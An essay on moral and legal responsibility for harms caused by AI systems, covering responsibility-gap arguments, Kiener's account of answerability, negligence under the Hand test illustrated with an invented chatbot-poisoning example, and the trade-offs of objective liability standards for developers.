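Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. If the machine changes its own behaviour through experience, nobody may have enough knowledge or control to deserve responsibility for what it does. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers for behaviour they could not predict, or the commander for an attack he did not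 order, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsibility instead. He understands responsibility as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care but, by bad luck, runs over a child. The driver would show contempt for the family if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He owes them at least an acknowledgement and an account of what happened.

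In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software makes a self-driving car speed up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and both had an obligation to guard against accidents, so both are answerable. If testers, regulators and designers also contributed, they would be answerable too, without making Carol or Dan any less so.

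This differs from strict liability, under which a company pays even if it proves it took every precaution. On Kiener's account, such proof can protect a person from blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also separates having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it.

Matthias and Sparrow could reply that they care about a gap in blame, and that this gap remains. Kiener questions whether people would still need blame once they had a fair practice of making one another answer, although he accepts blame where an inquiry finds fault. Such a practice may satisfy a family who want to know what happened, but a deliberate poisoning seems to call for more than an explanation.

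Kiener recognises a different problem. Nobody can question hundreds of contributors, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how companies make this worse by using disclaimers and terms of service to shift accountability to users or to the AI system. The law partly solves the problem for compensation. Product liability designates the manufacturer as a liable party in advance, and in many legal systems a victim can recover her whole loss from one of several responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves.

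### When a model's representations still matter

What the model represented can help a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done, even under an objective standard. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for negligence, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. That loss is the reduction in the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of the injury.

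Suppose a chatbot's answers poison 20 people a year, at an average loss of $10,000 each, or $200,000 in total. These figures are invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if the errors are like version A | Loss prevented if they are like version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more photographs | $30,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Train the model to report what it represents | $50,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
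| Stop it from calling any wild mushroom edible | $20,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

If the errors are like version B, a developer that did not add photographs was negligent by Hand's test. If they are like version A, more photographs would have wasted money, and the developer's fault was not training the model to be honest. To choose between these claims, a court needs evidence about what the model represented. But the last precaution is worth its cost in both cases, so a plaintiff who relies on it does not need to show what the model represented. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* similarly says that people repairing a decision process usually rely on explanations to make sure they change the right part.

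Examining a model's representations after an accident can also show what earlier testing would have revealed. If a probe or a few reruns show that the chatbot could identify the species, the same tests would probably have shown it before release. The court then has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run them. Under a related rule in the European directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Better methods for reading models will therefore make the defence harder to use.

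A rule that held developers liable only for what they actually knew would discourage them from using methods such as probes, because a recorded warning could become evidence against them. Objective standards weaken that incentive, since a developer that did not look may still be liable for what it would have found.

### The price of objective standards

Objective standards can require the same compensation for very different acts. Under strict liability, a developer whose chatbot made an error that no test could have revealed pays an injured user as much as one that knew about the fault and hid it. Negligence excuses reasonable mistakes, but it requires the same compensation from a developer that carelessly missed a fault as from one that concealed it. Concealment is harder to discover than carelessness and more likely to continue, so it might be profitable for a company that had to pay only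 for the injuries it was caught causing.

The usual solution is to reserve some penalties for worse states of mind. Many American states allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only if the defendant acted maliciously or consciously disregarded a risk. Imprisonment normally requires more than ordinary carelessness. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to replace knowledge or purpose with reasonable care is therefore much easier to accept for compensation than for serious crimes. In a criminal case, it could send an engineer to prison for an ordinary mistake, and subjective standards protect her liberty even if the program has none.

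A senator who sues a newspaper over a false statement about her must prove actual malice, so honest mistakes are protected. If chatbots had to meet a standard of reasonable care instead, their developers might train them to avoid discussing senators, and readers would lose true information along with false. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law does not shield a malicious speaker just because people want to listen. But their answer doesn't address merely careless speakers, whom the actual malice rule protects partly for the sake of public debate.
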